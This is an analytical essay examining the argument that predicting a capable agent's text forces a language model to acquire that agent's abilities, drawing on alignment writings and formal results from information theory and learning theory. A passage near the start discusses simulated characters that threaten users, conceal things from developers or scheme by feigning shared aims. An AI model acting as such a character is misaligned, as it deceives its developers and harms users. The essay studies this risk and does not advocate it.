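# The argument that predicting a capable agent's text requires that agent's capabilities

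## The argument, its premises and its sources

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given everything before it. Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, most of them written by people. Many of those people were skilled at something, such as chess, contract law, supply planning or finding bugs. Some writers on AI safety argue that a network cannot become very accurate at predicting such people's writing without becoming able to do what they do. They usually add that the network can use whatever it has learned when it writes in the voice of a character, including one who lies and schemes.

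### The training task

Text reaches the network as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. At each position the network takes in the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token that might follow. The training program then looks up the token that really came next and takes the negative logarithm of the probability the network had given it. The average over all N tokens is the prediction loss:

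L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

If the next word is "bishop" and the network gave it a probability of 1/4, the penalty is 2 bits; at 1/2 it would have been 1 bit.

Training changes the network's internal numbers, its weights, in many small steps, each meant to lower L. This task is called next-token prediction, and a base model is one trained only on it. The chatbots people use have had a good deal of further training. One run through the network's fixed number of layers, called a forward pass, yields the probabilities for one token.

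Two properties of the loss recur in the dispute. First, it is lowest, on average, when the network's probabilities match the real frequencies. If a chess player blunders in a certain kind of position one time in five, the best prediction gives blunders a probability of 20 per cent. The task is therefore to predict what the writer did, even if it was unwise. Second, part of the loss remains whatever the network learns. When a text reports the tosses of a fair coin, each result adds one bit to the loss of even the best predictor. This remainder, the irreducible entropy, depends on the generator, which is the process that produced the text (a person, a program, an event in the world), and on how much the context reveals about that process.

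### Simulator and character

A base model can also write text. A program picks a token at random according to the network's probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. The output depends on the opening. The network will probably continue a physician's case notes in the style of a physician and a ransom letter in the style of a kidnapper. If the text is a quarrel between two people, the same network writes both people's lines.

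Since 2022 many people have used the terms "simulator" and "simulacra". The simulator is the network, a fixed rule for getting from one state of a text to the next. The simulacra, or simulated characters, are the speakers or agents whose words the network produces when it continues a text or plays a role. The simulator is compared to the laws of physics, which govern everything a student does in an exam, although a bad mark reflects the student's grasp of the material. Likewise, a wrong answer from a base model may only show that the prompt called up an ignorant speaker. On this view, the polite assistant in a chatbot is also a character, which further training has made the default.

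The character's goals may differ from the network's, if the network has any. The character may also be less skilled, since a strong network can simulate an incompetent character. The usual formulation is that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to the limit of its own ability. This doesn't determine how close a given character comes to that limit.

### The four premises

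Planning here means choosing a present step by working out what later steps it makes possible. Competence means the ability to reach goals across varied and new situations, and the measure of it is results, however expert or inexpert the text may sound. With these terms the argument has four premises:

1. Text by skilled agents contains regularities that come from the agents' planning.
2. A model that misses those regularities has a higher loss than a model that captures them.
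3. There is no cheaper route to the same low loss than acquiring the ability to plan as the agents do.
4. What the model acquires in this way is available to it when it produces text as a character.

A programmer might write a small function for reading dates near the top of a file because she knows that the report 200 lines further down will need it. Someone who has only the lines above it, but who understands what the program is for and how one would build it, can guess that such a function is coming. It is hard to deny that skilled writing is full of regularities like this, which come from the writer's plan, and that failing to predict them increases the loss. The increase may be small, though, and the context may leave much of the plan undetermined.

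The argument depends much more on the premise that the model has no easier way to predict the text. A model might predict a date function, for example, only because files that begin by loading a certain library nearly always define one. Regularities like this in wording and form, which help prediction without representing what the text is about, are called surface statistics. How well a model can predict by relying on them is an empirical question that the formula for L doesn't settle. The last premise is about what happens when the model generates text. A model could in principle have a skill that it uses for predicting but that some of its characters never get to use.

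The conclusion matters because it affects how dangerous a language model can be when it plays a role. When a model threatens a user or conceals something from its developers, a common reassurance is that it's only role-play, because the training data is full of stories about treacherous machines and the model has continued one of them. That explanation may be right, but whether a forged payment order goes through depends on how good the forgery is, not on whether the intention behind it was sincere. Scheming, in the sense used in AI safety, is pretending to share the developers' aims while working towards others. If a simulated schemer can use all of the model's competence, it is as dangerous as a sincere one for as long as the role lasts. If it has only the manner of a schemer, it will produce a lot of menacing talk and few plans that work. A model predicting a story might even make the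 plan fail, because ambitious villains in fiction often overlook something.

### Three claims that come apart

People who discuss the argument tend to run together three claims that can be true or false separately.

The no-ceiling claim is that a model already as able as the people who wrote the text it predicts could still lower its loss by becoming more able. It is the best known of the three claims, but it is not one of the argument's premises. The requirement claim is that a model cannot reach low loss on a skilled agent's text without that agent's skill. It combines the premises about planning, loss and the lack of an easier route. The inheritance claim is the general form of the remaining premise, that any character a model simulates can use the competence the model has acquired.

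The requirement claim and the claim that there is no ceiling can each be true without the other. A collection of text might contain both a grandmaster's games and a century of share prices. A model can almost always gain something by predicting the share prices better, so there is no ceiling. But it might predict the grandmaster's moves almost as well as anyone could from opening books and habits of piece placement, if several good moves are usually available and the choice among them is close to chance. The requirement claim would then be false for the grandmaster. Another collection might contain only games that one deterministic chess program played against itself. If no shortcut reproduces its moves, a model has to match the program's skill to predict them. Once it does, its loss is zero and playing better chess would gain it nothing, so the requirement claim holds and the ceiling is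 exactly the program's level.

Inheritance varies independently of both. A model could find strong chess moves whenever the text is a game score, yet be unable to use any of that skill when the text is a novel describing a character's game. That model would satisfy the requirement claim for chess players but not the inheritance claim. With a mediocre model, every character might be able to use all of the model's limited abilities.

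None of this establishes what a real network learns. The no-ceiling claim describes the direction in which training pushes a network, but one with a fixed number of layers and finite training text may stop improving at any point.

### Where the argument comes from

The requirement claim is older than the models people now apply it to. Alignment researchers discussed it in the days of neural Turing machines, which were networks with an external memory that they could read and write. They asked how a machine could predict a person who is making plans. Simulating the person physically would take far too much computation, so one participant suggested that the predictor might work out what the person is trying to achieve and then apply its own planning ability to the same goal. Another participant doubted this, arguing that an approximate model of how somebody thinks already predicts a good deal,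 and that a system doesn't need a planning faculty to do this, just as it doesn't need a weather faculty to predict the weather.

The reply to that objection narrowed the claim to long tasks. Recognising shallow patterns may be enough to predict an answer that a person gives within a minute. To predict an answer that takes somebody two weeks of mathematics, the predictor has to decide which intermediate questions are worth pursuing. A predictor that does this well plans at least as competently as the person, though perhaps by quite different steps. The participant who made this case was not completely convinced by it. The same exchange already contained a version of the safety worry. A system that is very good at planning but mediocre at working out what people are planning for could predict well during training and later produce a plan for the wrong objective. Later versions of the argument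 have mostly dropped the restriction to long tasks, even though the argument is most plausible for them.

The fullest early statement of the argument as applied to language models is Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), published in the month OpenAI announced GPT-3. Branwen calls his version the pretraining thesis, after the initial phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. It starts from the observation that human writing relies on logic, causality and a knowledge of how objects behave. A model learning to predict this writing picks up the easy regularities early and still has the hard ones to learn.

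Branwen describes what a model learns as its loss falls, measured in bits per character rather than per token, and sums up the pattern as "The last bits are deepest." A model that has learned nothing needs 8 bits. Learning how frequent letters and spaces are reduces this to about 5, and learning which words exist, with some punctuation, reduces it to 3 or 4. Learning associations between words brings it below 3. At around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 a sample can sound human for a few sentences before contradicting itself, for example by treating a living character as dead. People reach about 0.7 on the same task. Branwen attributes the remaining gap to the model misjudging causes, losing the thread of an essay, or failing to follow a dozen dinner guests who are manoeuvring against one another for power.

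He also argues that memorisation should eventually fail. A network can probably store tens of thousands of worked additions in the space that a general method for addition would take, so at first memorising is the simpler solution. But the network cannot store all the arithmetic on the internet. As the number of examples grows, a network that relies on memory becomes enormous or inaccurate, and the general method becomes the better solution. This is persuasive for arithmetic, since the method is short and the examples are practically endless. It is much less clear that the argument applies to strategy or deception, where the examples are fewer and noisier and nobody knows how long a general method would be.

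Branwen writes that he at first found the thesis logically impeccable but unconvincing, like schemes that solve intelligence in theory given a computer bigger than the universe. He thought that learning to reason might need more text than exists, and that a model might go on absorbing facts and turns of phrase forever without learning to reason. GPT-3 changed his mind, because its loss kept falling as predicted and it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. That is evidence that low loss and new abilities arrive together in practice, but it is weaker evidence that the abilities are necessary for low loss. His strongest formulation, that only true understanding suffices for ideal prediction, concerns an ideal that no trained model reaches.

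A sceptical essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, credits Branwen and others with this line of thought and identifies its assumption that more computation and data will push the loss all the way down to the intrinsic entropy of text, the noise left when a predictor has accounted for every pattern, including arbitrarily hard ones. The loss may instead level off earlier, in which case an argument about models that reach this minimum has little bearing on models that don't.

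Cleo Nardo gives the clearest separate treatment of the no-ceiling claim in *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, where GPT-N stands for a future GPT model. Nardo argues that predicting text written by people requires modeling what they were writing about as well as the people themselves. This answers the intuition that, if people wrote all the text, a model could do no better than to model those people, and would have no use for facts they don't know, such as the genome of the next pandemic virus, or for proofs they can't find. Suppose the internet contains many games between copies of Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human. A person typed or pasted in the moves, but a model would have to play at Stockfish's level to predict them. One commenter added the example of results sections in scientific papers, where the researchers had to run the experiment to learn the results.

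Nardo argues only that human authorship of the text doesn't rule out a model learning superhuman chess. The model may still never learn it, since its architecture might not allow it. Another reader mentioned a more modest way to exceed the human level. Experts specialise, so a model that equalled each expert in that expert's own field would be far more capable than any one of them. A third preferred Janus's thesis that such models are simulators, and was told that the two views were the same. They do overlap, since on both views the model predicts the whole process behind the text. But producing superhuman moves in a game score is different from simulating a character who can use that chess skill elsewhere.

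In 2023 the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, about the ceiling, and Sutskever rejected it. "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality," he said, including the thoughts, feelings and ideas behind what people write. He then went further than Nardo, suggesting that one could ask a good enough network what a person of great insight and wisdom would do. He said that nobody like that exists, but that there was a fair chance the network could extrapolate from the ordinary people in its data, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

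Patel asked where the insight would come from. The loss compares predictions with existing text, so nothing in training checks the words of an imaginary genius. Their quality depends on how well the network generalises. Expecting it to generalise well enough is a further assumption, beyond the claim that low loss requires understanding. This assumption is close to the inheritance claim but stronger, because the character is supposed to be more capable than anyone whose writing the model had to predict.

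The best-known text in this history is *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet, and argues that this may take more intelligence than even the smartest person who wrote any of it had. His examples include lists of numbers with their prime factors, news reports of events that nobody foresaw, and mistakes that people simply make but the model has to predict. He was responding to the argument that a system that learns from human text cannot become smarter than that text.

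Readers disagreed about how much more he meant to claim. One reviewer complained that the title and the last line ("GPTs are not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors") describe what the models are, whereas the body of the post only supports a statement about their training task. In the comments Yudkowsky affirmed the modest reading that the task demands more than human ability, so a system trained on it won't necessarily end up only as competent as a human. He explicitly denied that the models of the day had got that far. On this reading the post establishes the no-ceiling claim but adds no support for the other two. It even counts slightly against a literal version of the requirement claim, because Yudkowsky thinks it would be surprising if a system with such an unhuman task ended up thinking the way humans do. He leads one to expect a system that is skilled at what people do but works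 by different means.

People still make the argument, although one reviewer of Yudkowsky's post thought the question was already academic by 2024 because developers were using synthetic data and reinforcement learning as well as human text. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), an issue of the newsletter AGI Friday, restates it with an example from Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. In the example, doctors write notes on patients with a new disease that none of them understands. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later runs a fever, and the doctor records both. A model that has to predict "fever" from the first half of the note can use the association between coughs and fevers, and it will often be right. To become more accurate, it would eventually need something like a theory of the disease. The example supports the no-ceiling claim, since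 the doctor needed no theory to write the note. It also shows how much a simple guess can reduce the loss, which favours the argument's critics.

The newsletter points to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander against dismissing language models as "just" next-token predictors. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* he argues that prediction is the criterion by which training shaped the network and does not describe what happens inside it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet they do arithmetic without thinking about reproduction. He cites a study by Anthropic of how its model Claude predicts the end of a line. The network tracks its position in the line with curves that wind through a six-dimensional space, and compares positions by rotating these curves. So training on prediction can produce elaborate machinery that nobody would have guessed from the task.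 But placing a line break correctly requires keeping track of length, whereas critics of the argument dispute that predicting the text of people who plan requires planning in the same way.

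## Why predicting can be harder than generating

A web page might contain the row "8633, 89, 97", which is a number followed by its two prime factors. Whoever made the row began with 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A predictor has to take the row from left to right, so it can't reliably put a high probability on 89 without factoring 8633. Once it has 89, it can get 97 by division. When the primes have several hundred digits, a computer can still multiply them almost instantly, but nobody knows how to recover them from the product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. If the row listed the primes first, the predictor would only have to multiply, as the writer did.

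*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* also uses hashes as an example. A hash function turns any text into a short string of random-looking characters, and a good one is quick to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a page lists hashes, each followed by the phrase it came from. The writer picked each phrase and used a program to compute its hash, but the predictor gets the hash first and would have to reverse the function to predict the phrase.

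Someone forging the page in the hash example would choose a phrase, compute its hash and print the hash first. One participant in the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* points out that a network trained on prediction will not learn this trick, even if it can compute hashes. If it chose a phrase in advance and gave the matching hash nearly all the probability, it would incur an enormous penalty, because the real page would almost always show a different hash. Training therefore teaches it to treat the characters of a hash as equally likely, so when it writes, it produces a meaningless hash and then an unrelated phrase. Yudkowsky contrasts such a predictor with a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes samples and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The first network only has to make a matching hash and phrase, and it can choose both. Paul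 Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that such a network would have an even harder task than a predictor if it had to complete a text that someone else had begun.

Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, noted that writers often report an outcome before the events that led to it, so a predictor may have to reason backwards. He suggested that if a predictor were good enough at predicting chess games whose headers name the winner, a header saying that White wins could make it play at a superhuman level. This needs more argument, because if humans played all the games it learned from, the header is mostly evidence that White played well or Black blundered. A predictor that matches how often each move occurs in the games White won will play White like a human who happened to win.

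A doctor writing case notes on a bat farmer's unexplained disease only has to read a thermometer to record the fever, but a predictor has no thermometer and has to infer it. According to *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a predictor that understood the disease well enough to expect the fever could also predict which medicine helps. But if the fever depends on how much virus the farmer inhaled, and the notes don't record this, part of the predictor's loss is irreducible.

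Yudkowsky's simplest example is a made-up word. Someone asked for random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." The speaker can say anything. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has perhaps read everything the speaker ever posted online and, after hearing the first three words, gives "mongo" a probability of 20 per cent. Its loss on that word is 2.3 bits. A predictor that knew only that a five-letter word was coming, and thought all letters equally likely, would have a loss of 23.5 bits. The 21-bit difference is large for one word, but to achieve it the predictor has to reconstruct the speaker's state of mind from outside.

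He adds that people work for hours or days on much of what they publish. A network like GPT-4 has to predict each token of that text in a single forward pass, which he puts at 200 serial steps "or however many layers it's got". A person can spend an hour writing the verses of a rap battle that the network has to predict on the fly. Several readers replied that people also rap on the fly.

These texts are hard to predict because the writer has something the predictor lacks, such as the factors, the thermometer or more time, and none of these is much of a skill. The examples therefore support the no-ceiling claim but give much less support to the requirement claim, which needs the difficulty to come from the writer's skill. Yudkowsky himself compares the predictor to someone predicting how a flint handaxe will chip. That person uses knowledge of stone, rather than a general ability to be any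 piece of flint and an easy way of choosing which piece to be. Similarly, a predictor might know a lot about plans without being a planner, although the comparison is weaker there because the most efficient way of knowing about plans may be the ability to make them.

### Computing time

Cryptographers have made the hash example precise. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string. In the next-bit test an algorithm A sees the first i bits of the output and guesses the next one. The generator passes if, for every position i and every efficient A,

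Pr[A(x₁ … xᵢ) = xᵢ₊₁] ≤ 1/2 + ε(n)

Here n is the length of the seed, and "efficient" means that running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The function ε(n) shrinks faster than one over any power of n. Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali introduced the test in the early 1980s. Andrew Yao then proved that any generator that passes it also passes every other efficient test for randomness.

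Cryptographers have proved that such generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle the most famous open problem in computer science by showing that P is not equal to NP. Most researchers believe that one-way functions exist, and the security of online banking depends on it.

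A page of code running on a phone might generate a million bits of output from a 256-bit seed. A predictor with unlimited time could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds, rule out those that don't match the output so far and, after a few hundred bits, predict the rest without a mistake. The irreducible entropy of the whole output is therefore at most 256 bits, or about 0.0003 bits per bit of text. But if the assumption holds, every predictor that runs in a feasible time has an average loss of about 1 bit per bit of text.

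The result is about computing time and involves no planning, since the generator has no aim and compares no alternatives. It also shows why we can't use a text's difficulty to infer what a network will learn from it. Pseudorandom text can be about as hard to predict perfectly as any text could be, yet a network can learn nothing from it, because a predictor that always answers "50 per cent" does as well as any feasible predictor.

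### Memory

Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, study the same gap in memory for sources simple enough to allow an exact answer. They picture a mouse running from a fox, and ask whether the mouse can generate its path with less memory than the fox needs to predict it.

One of the paper's examples is a coin whose odds depend slightly on its last result. The odds might be 55 to 45 in one direction after heads and 55 to 45 in the other direction after tails (p = q = 0.45 in the paper's notation). An optimal predictor has to remember the last result, which takes exactly 1 bit because heads and tails are equally common in the long run. The predictor needs the full bit however slight the dependence is, and needs no memory only when the coin is perfectly fair.

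A generator can manage with less. One that the paper examines has three internal states, which it occupies with probabilities 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. In the middle state it tosses a fair coin. In each outer state it produces a fixed result, heads in one and tails in the other. After heads it moves to the middle state nine times in ten, and otherwise to one of the outer states. After tails it does the same with the other outer state. The occasional fixed result is just enough to turn odds of 50 to 50 into 55 to 45. The memory needed is the entropy of the three probabilities:

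H = −(0.90 log₂ 0.90 + 2 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.57 bits

Three states take less memory than two because the generator spends nearly all its time in one of them, so recording its state takes few bits on average. This average applies when the states of many such generators are stored together; a single generator still has to distinguish three states. Ruebeck and colleagues construct a two-state generator that uses even less memory and prove that it is minimal, so the real gap at these odds is wider than 0.43 bits.

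The predictor can't use the same method, because it can remember only what past results reveal. After heads, those results don't show whether the generator is now in the fair state or the fixed one, so the generator has information about the next toss that no observer has. Similarly, a speaker may have settled on the made-up word "mongo" a moment before saying it, and so know something that listeners don't.

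Without memory, the predictor's best prediction is always 50 per cent, and its loss is 1 bit per toss. Storing one bit lowers the loss to 0.993 bits, the entropy of a 55 to 45 coin, which saves only 0.007 bits per toss. According to the paper, the gap between prediction and generation is greatest for coins that are nearly independent of their past, and memory saves the predictor least on those same coins. A predictor short of memory would do better to ignore this coin and use the space for something else.

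In this setting, generation never needs more memory than prediction, because anything that can predict a source exactly can also generate it by sampling from its own predictions. This is the closest of the formal results to the claim that predicting an agent's text requires the agent's capabilities, but it still falls well short of it. The result compares the predictor with the smallest possible generator of the same text, and a human writer is usually far from the smallest. For example, a chess player may think for ten minutes and then play the move that every opening book recommends, which a table of openings would also have generated. The result also assumes exact prediction of every possible future, which no language model achieves.

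A predictor of the slightly dependent coin needs to remember only the last result. Usually, though, the generator has a hidden state, and the predictor must keep an estimate of it. Suppose a machine has two biased coins, one that lands heads nine times in ten and one that lands tails nine times in ten. It tosses one of them repeatedly, with a one in ten chance of switching coins after each toss. The machine needs a single bit to record which coin it is using. An observer who sees only the results starts with a 50 per cent probability that the machine is using the heads-biased coin. After one head, the probability that the machine will use that coin for the next toss is 82 per cent. After two heads it is 88 per cent, and after a head followed by a tail it is 37 per cent. Nearly every new sequence of results gives a different probability, so a perfect observer needs enough memory to distinguish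 an unlimited number of values.

The general rule for updating the estimate is Bayes' theorem:

b′ = b T⁽ˣ⁾ / (b T⁽ˣ⁾ 1)

The row b lists the observer's probabilities for the hidden states, and x is the latest symbol. Entry (i, j) of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a generator in state i emits x and moves to state j. The 1 is a column of ones, and dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. Riechers and Crutchfield (2018), in *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I*, point out that a perfect predictor typically has to distinguish uncountably many features even when the generator has finitely many states. Much of their paper develops the algebra for calculating exactly with such estimates of the hidden state.

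In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai, Riechers and colleagues tested whether trained networks keep estimates of this kind. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in current language models, to predict the output of generators with a few hidden states. With three states, an observer's estimate is a point in a triangle, and for the generator they chose, an ideal observer's estimates form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's internal activity to these points and recovered the same fractal. The networks also distinguished between estimates that imply the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for later ones.

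This is good evidence that a network trained only to predict the next token can learn to track the hidden state of whatever produced the text. It doesn't show that the network can learn to plan. In these experiments, a small fixed table determines how one state leads to the next, and once the network has learned the table and knows the state, the remaining computation is simple multiplication. When the text comes from a person with a plan, working out her next step from her current state may be the hard part. For example, a predictor could know what a general wants and what forces he has, and still not know what he will do.

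### Program length

One can also measure a predictor by the length of its program. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2018; first appeared in 2006) asks how long that program must be if the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data. The predictor guesses each symbol in a sequence of zeros and ones from the symbols before it, and it learns the sequence if its mistakes eventually stop. The complexity of a sequence, K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that implements it.

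For every predictor, there is a sequence on which it gets every symbol wrong. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and writing down the opposite of each guess. The program is the predictor plus a few instructions, so the sequence is about as simple as the predictor. Giving probabilities instead of guesses doesn't help much, because the sequence can always continue with the symbol to which the predictor gives the lower probability, and the predictor then does no better than chance.

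Legg's main theorem (4.3) follows quickly. Suppose a predictor p can learn every sequence whose complexity is at most n. Some sequence defeats p, and by assumption that sequence must have a complexity greater than n. But the sequence is hardly more complex than p itself. So, for a constant c that doesn't depend on n,

K(p) > n − c

A predictor that can predict everything up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself. Legg also shows that it need not be much more complex.

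The theorem doesn't prove that predicting clever writers takes a clever predictor, because it concerns a single predictor that has to learn every sequence in a huge class, including sequences constructed to contradict its predictions. For a particular sequence, the predictor can be simpler than the program that generates it. Legg's Lemma 3.2 describes a predictor that always guesses 0. It learns any sequence that consists of a random string, however long, followed by zeros forever, although a program that generates the sequence has to contain the whole random string. Similarly, a program that repeats a billion random digits without end has to contain those digits. A predictor only needs to detect the repetition and look back one period, so it can read the digits from the text instead of storing them in its own program.

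Ordinary text has milder versions of this. The conclusion of a long technical report may take months of expert work to reach, but a predictor that has read the body can anticipate much of the conclusion by paraphrasing. How much expert text can be predicted this way is an empirical question, but the lemma alone rules out any general law that a predictor must be at least as complex as its generator.

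Another of Legg's results makes the theorem much less important in practice. A single short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth symbol some program produces within 2ⁿ steps. After n symbols, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, and predicts the next symbol from the first one whose output matches the sequence so far. The sequences that require a long predictor are so slow to compute that nobody will ever see one. Legg remarks that the problem becomes trivial if the generator's time is limited and the predictor's isn't. But the short predictor is far too slow to use, since after 1,000 bits it has to run about 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰⁰¹ steps each. So a short program is enough in principle to predict text that people or machines produce, and the main obstacle is computing time.

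### Generating without knowing the source

In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan study generation without using probabilities. An adversary picks a language, meaning an infinite set of strings, from a known list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the learner must produce a string that the adversary has not yet shown. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces belongs to the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for any list of candidates, even an infinite one, whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some learner always succeeds. Earlier work by E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown that identifying the language is impossible for most interesting lists.

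A learner can generate valid examples of a language without being able to identify the language. Suppose the candidate languages are "all whole numbers from −1 upwards", "all whole numbers from −2 upwards" and so on, together with "all whole numbers". A learner that always names a number larger than any it has seen will always name one that belongs to the language. But it can never be sure which language it is seeing. If the lowest number so far is −40, the language may stop there, or −41 may come next.

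Generation is easier here because the learner can restrict itself to safe outputs. A predictor would have to account for −41 to get its probabilities right. The theorem doesn't establish this point about prediction, though, since it compares generation with identification and contains no loss function. It addresses whether success is possible after some finite number of examples, but gives no bound on that number. It also contains nothing that corresponds to skill, because no string in it is better than another at achieving anything.

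These theorems give little support to the claim that predicting planners takes planning, because a program that plans well can rank high or low on any of the scales they use. A chess program that examines every line of play to a fixed depth needs little memory and fits on a page or two, but it is slow. A large table of opening moves is long and fast, and it does no planning. Time is the most relevant scale, since planning well usually involves considering many possibilities. But the strong result about time applies to text designed to hide its pattern, and people who write contracts or computer programs mostly want their readers to be able to follow them.

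### What a limited predictor learns

The best-known replies to Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* appeared under it within a day of publication and concern limited predictors. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, accepted that text predictors aren't limited to human intelligence, but objected to Yudkowsky's claim that their training task is harder than being an actual human. He argued that human brains also make predictions, about the signals from their senses. Without limits on time and memory, that task is just as hard, because doing it perfectly would mean understanding everything in the observable universe that can be understood. He gave the example of a friend who had helped analyse the collider data that led to the detection of the Higgs boson, work for which a human brain needs a model of what comes out of a very large number of particle collisions. Kulveit concluded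 that people and language models differ in what they predict, how they are built and what limits them, but not in how hard their task is.

He concluded that one has to look at how a system allocates its limited resources. Predicting the made-up word would take so much data and computation that he placed it "in the realm of philosophical experiments". A smart but limited predictor would devote very little of either to a list labelled as random. He wrote that, in principle, one can learn very little about what a system will do from what its loss function rewards. For example, people have a strong incentive to predict winning lottery numbers, and some try, but one can't learn anything about human intelligence from the size of the prize.

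Kulveit applied the same reasoning to mistakes. Yudkowsky had pointed out that an actress who correctly plays a person's errors is not as error-prone as that person. Kulveit distinguished systematic errors from random ones. Predicting random errors is like predicting the lottery, but the simplest way to predict systematic errors is often to emulate the process that led to them. Although Kulveit was criticising the post, this counts in favour of the requirement claim, because it means that limited resources sometimes push a predictor towards working as the writer does. Kulveit thought they could also push it towards predicting human output by very unhuman means. He therefore objected only to inferring what the system learns from the difficulty of the task, which leaves the requirement claim open.

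Christiano wrote that talk of the prediction task's difficulty doesn't mean much, since a model can keep improving at the task almost indefinitely and GPT was nowhere near the limit. When a reader asked why not, he described a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a cipher whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Playing this game perfectly requires breaking the cipher, which in one sense makes it much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that ignores the encrypted message and moves at random will win a third of its games. If training produces a program that wins only that often, the difficulty of perfect play is not evidence about its abilities.

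The game separates a task's difficulty in the limit from its difficulty at the loss a system has actually reached. Christiano, like Yudkowsky, expected a predictor to become much smarter than a human in the limit. But he thought GPT-4's loss on its own task was probably much easier to reach than human performance on the human task. He also expected AI to transform the world well before any model came near the limit. If he is right, how models get their abilities in the meantime is an empirical question. He also asked whether a model thinks in order to predict people or learns to think by predicting them.

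Yudkowsky replied to Kulveit that he was claiming only that human ability is not enough for the model's task. He agreed that prediction is not harder than every task a human brain could be described as performing. The belief he was attacking was common enough to be worth refuting. One reader had heard skilled Google engineers say that even enormous networks must stop at human-level intelligence because the internet is at that level. The reader found that the hash example changed the engineers' minds.

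A follow-up comment in the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argued that a task has no definite difficulty until somebody says how well it has to be done. Predicting the signals from a human retina well enough to live as a typical person is easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly, but that comparison isn't informative because the two standards are so different. If the standards are a typical person's life and GPT-4's actual accuracy, neither task is clearly harder, since people would fail at the model's task and the model would fail at theirs. A mind also isn't inferior to another system just because it fails at something that system can do. For example, a telephone can remember a random number of 50,000 digits, which most people can't. The same comment called GPT-4 superhuman in width because it models the writing of all humanity, a job that suits a single brain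 about as poorly as recommending products to a hundred million shoppers. A person who studied one writer in depth might well predict that writer better than GPT-4.

A reader who later defended Yudkowsky in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argued that Kulveit had focused too much on the minimum of the loss. In the reader's view, the post was about whether the loss still slopes downwards at roughly human ability, wherever the minimum is and whether or not any system can reach it. This is a fair account of what Yudkowsky later said he meant, but some of his examples fit it much better than others. In encrypted rock-paper-scissors, the loss has no slope around random play. As long as the players scramble each move with fresh random digits before encrypting it, a program that understands the cipher slightly better wins no more games, and its score stays at a third until it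 can break the cipher. The same is true of the hash example. With the prime factors, a network can make some early gains, because a large prime never ends in an even digit or a 5, but it then makes no more progress until it can factor.

Unlike the cipher, the doctors' notes reward each small improvement in a predictor's understanding of the disease. Its loss falls a little when it associates coughs with fevers, a little more when it learns that people who work with bats get worse fevers, and more again when it learns how many days pass between the cough and the fever. Training by many small steps can only follow small reductions in loss like these, so of Yudkowsky's examples, the notes are the best model for the requirement claim. If planners' text is like the notes, training can lead a network towards planning by degrees. If it is more like the cipher, where learning to plan doesn't reduce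 loss until the network can reproduce a whole plan, the network may well learn to predict only the general style of such text.

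## How much of the loss depends on competence

A model that misses the patterns that planning produces in text has a higher loss. How much higher matters, because a network of limited size will mostly learn whatever lowers its loss fastest.

### Entropy and error

Suppose that after a context c the real frequencies of the possible next tokens are p, and the model's probabilities are q. The model's expected loss is then the sum of two parts:

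E[−log₂ q(x | c)] = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

H(p) = −Σ p(x | c) log₂ p(x | c)

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x | c) log₂ [p(x | c) / q(x | c)]

H(p) is the irreducible entropy. D(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the predictor's error, and it is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise.

For the chess player who blunders one time in five, the entropy of "blunder or no blunder" is 0.72 bits. Someone who knows nothing about the player and gives a blunder a probability of 50 per cent has an expected loss of 1 bit, of which 0.28 is error. A grandmaster who sees the trap at once, and gives the blunder a probability of 1 per cent because nobody should fall for it, has an expected loss of 1.34 bits, of which 0.62 is error. She predicts worse than the person who knows nothing about the player, despite her skill at chess. To do better, she has to combine that skill with an accurate idea of how often this player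 blunders.

The error term therefore includes every kind of ignorance, such as missing facts, wrong estimates of how often people make mistakes, and missing skill. Training measures only the total loss, and the real frequencies are unknown, so nobody can tell from a trained model how that total splits. Some of the error may also be unavoidable for any predictor that has to finish in a reasonable time, as pseudorandom text shows.

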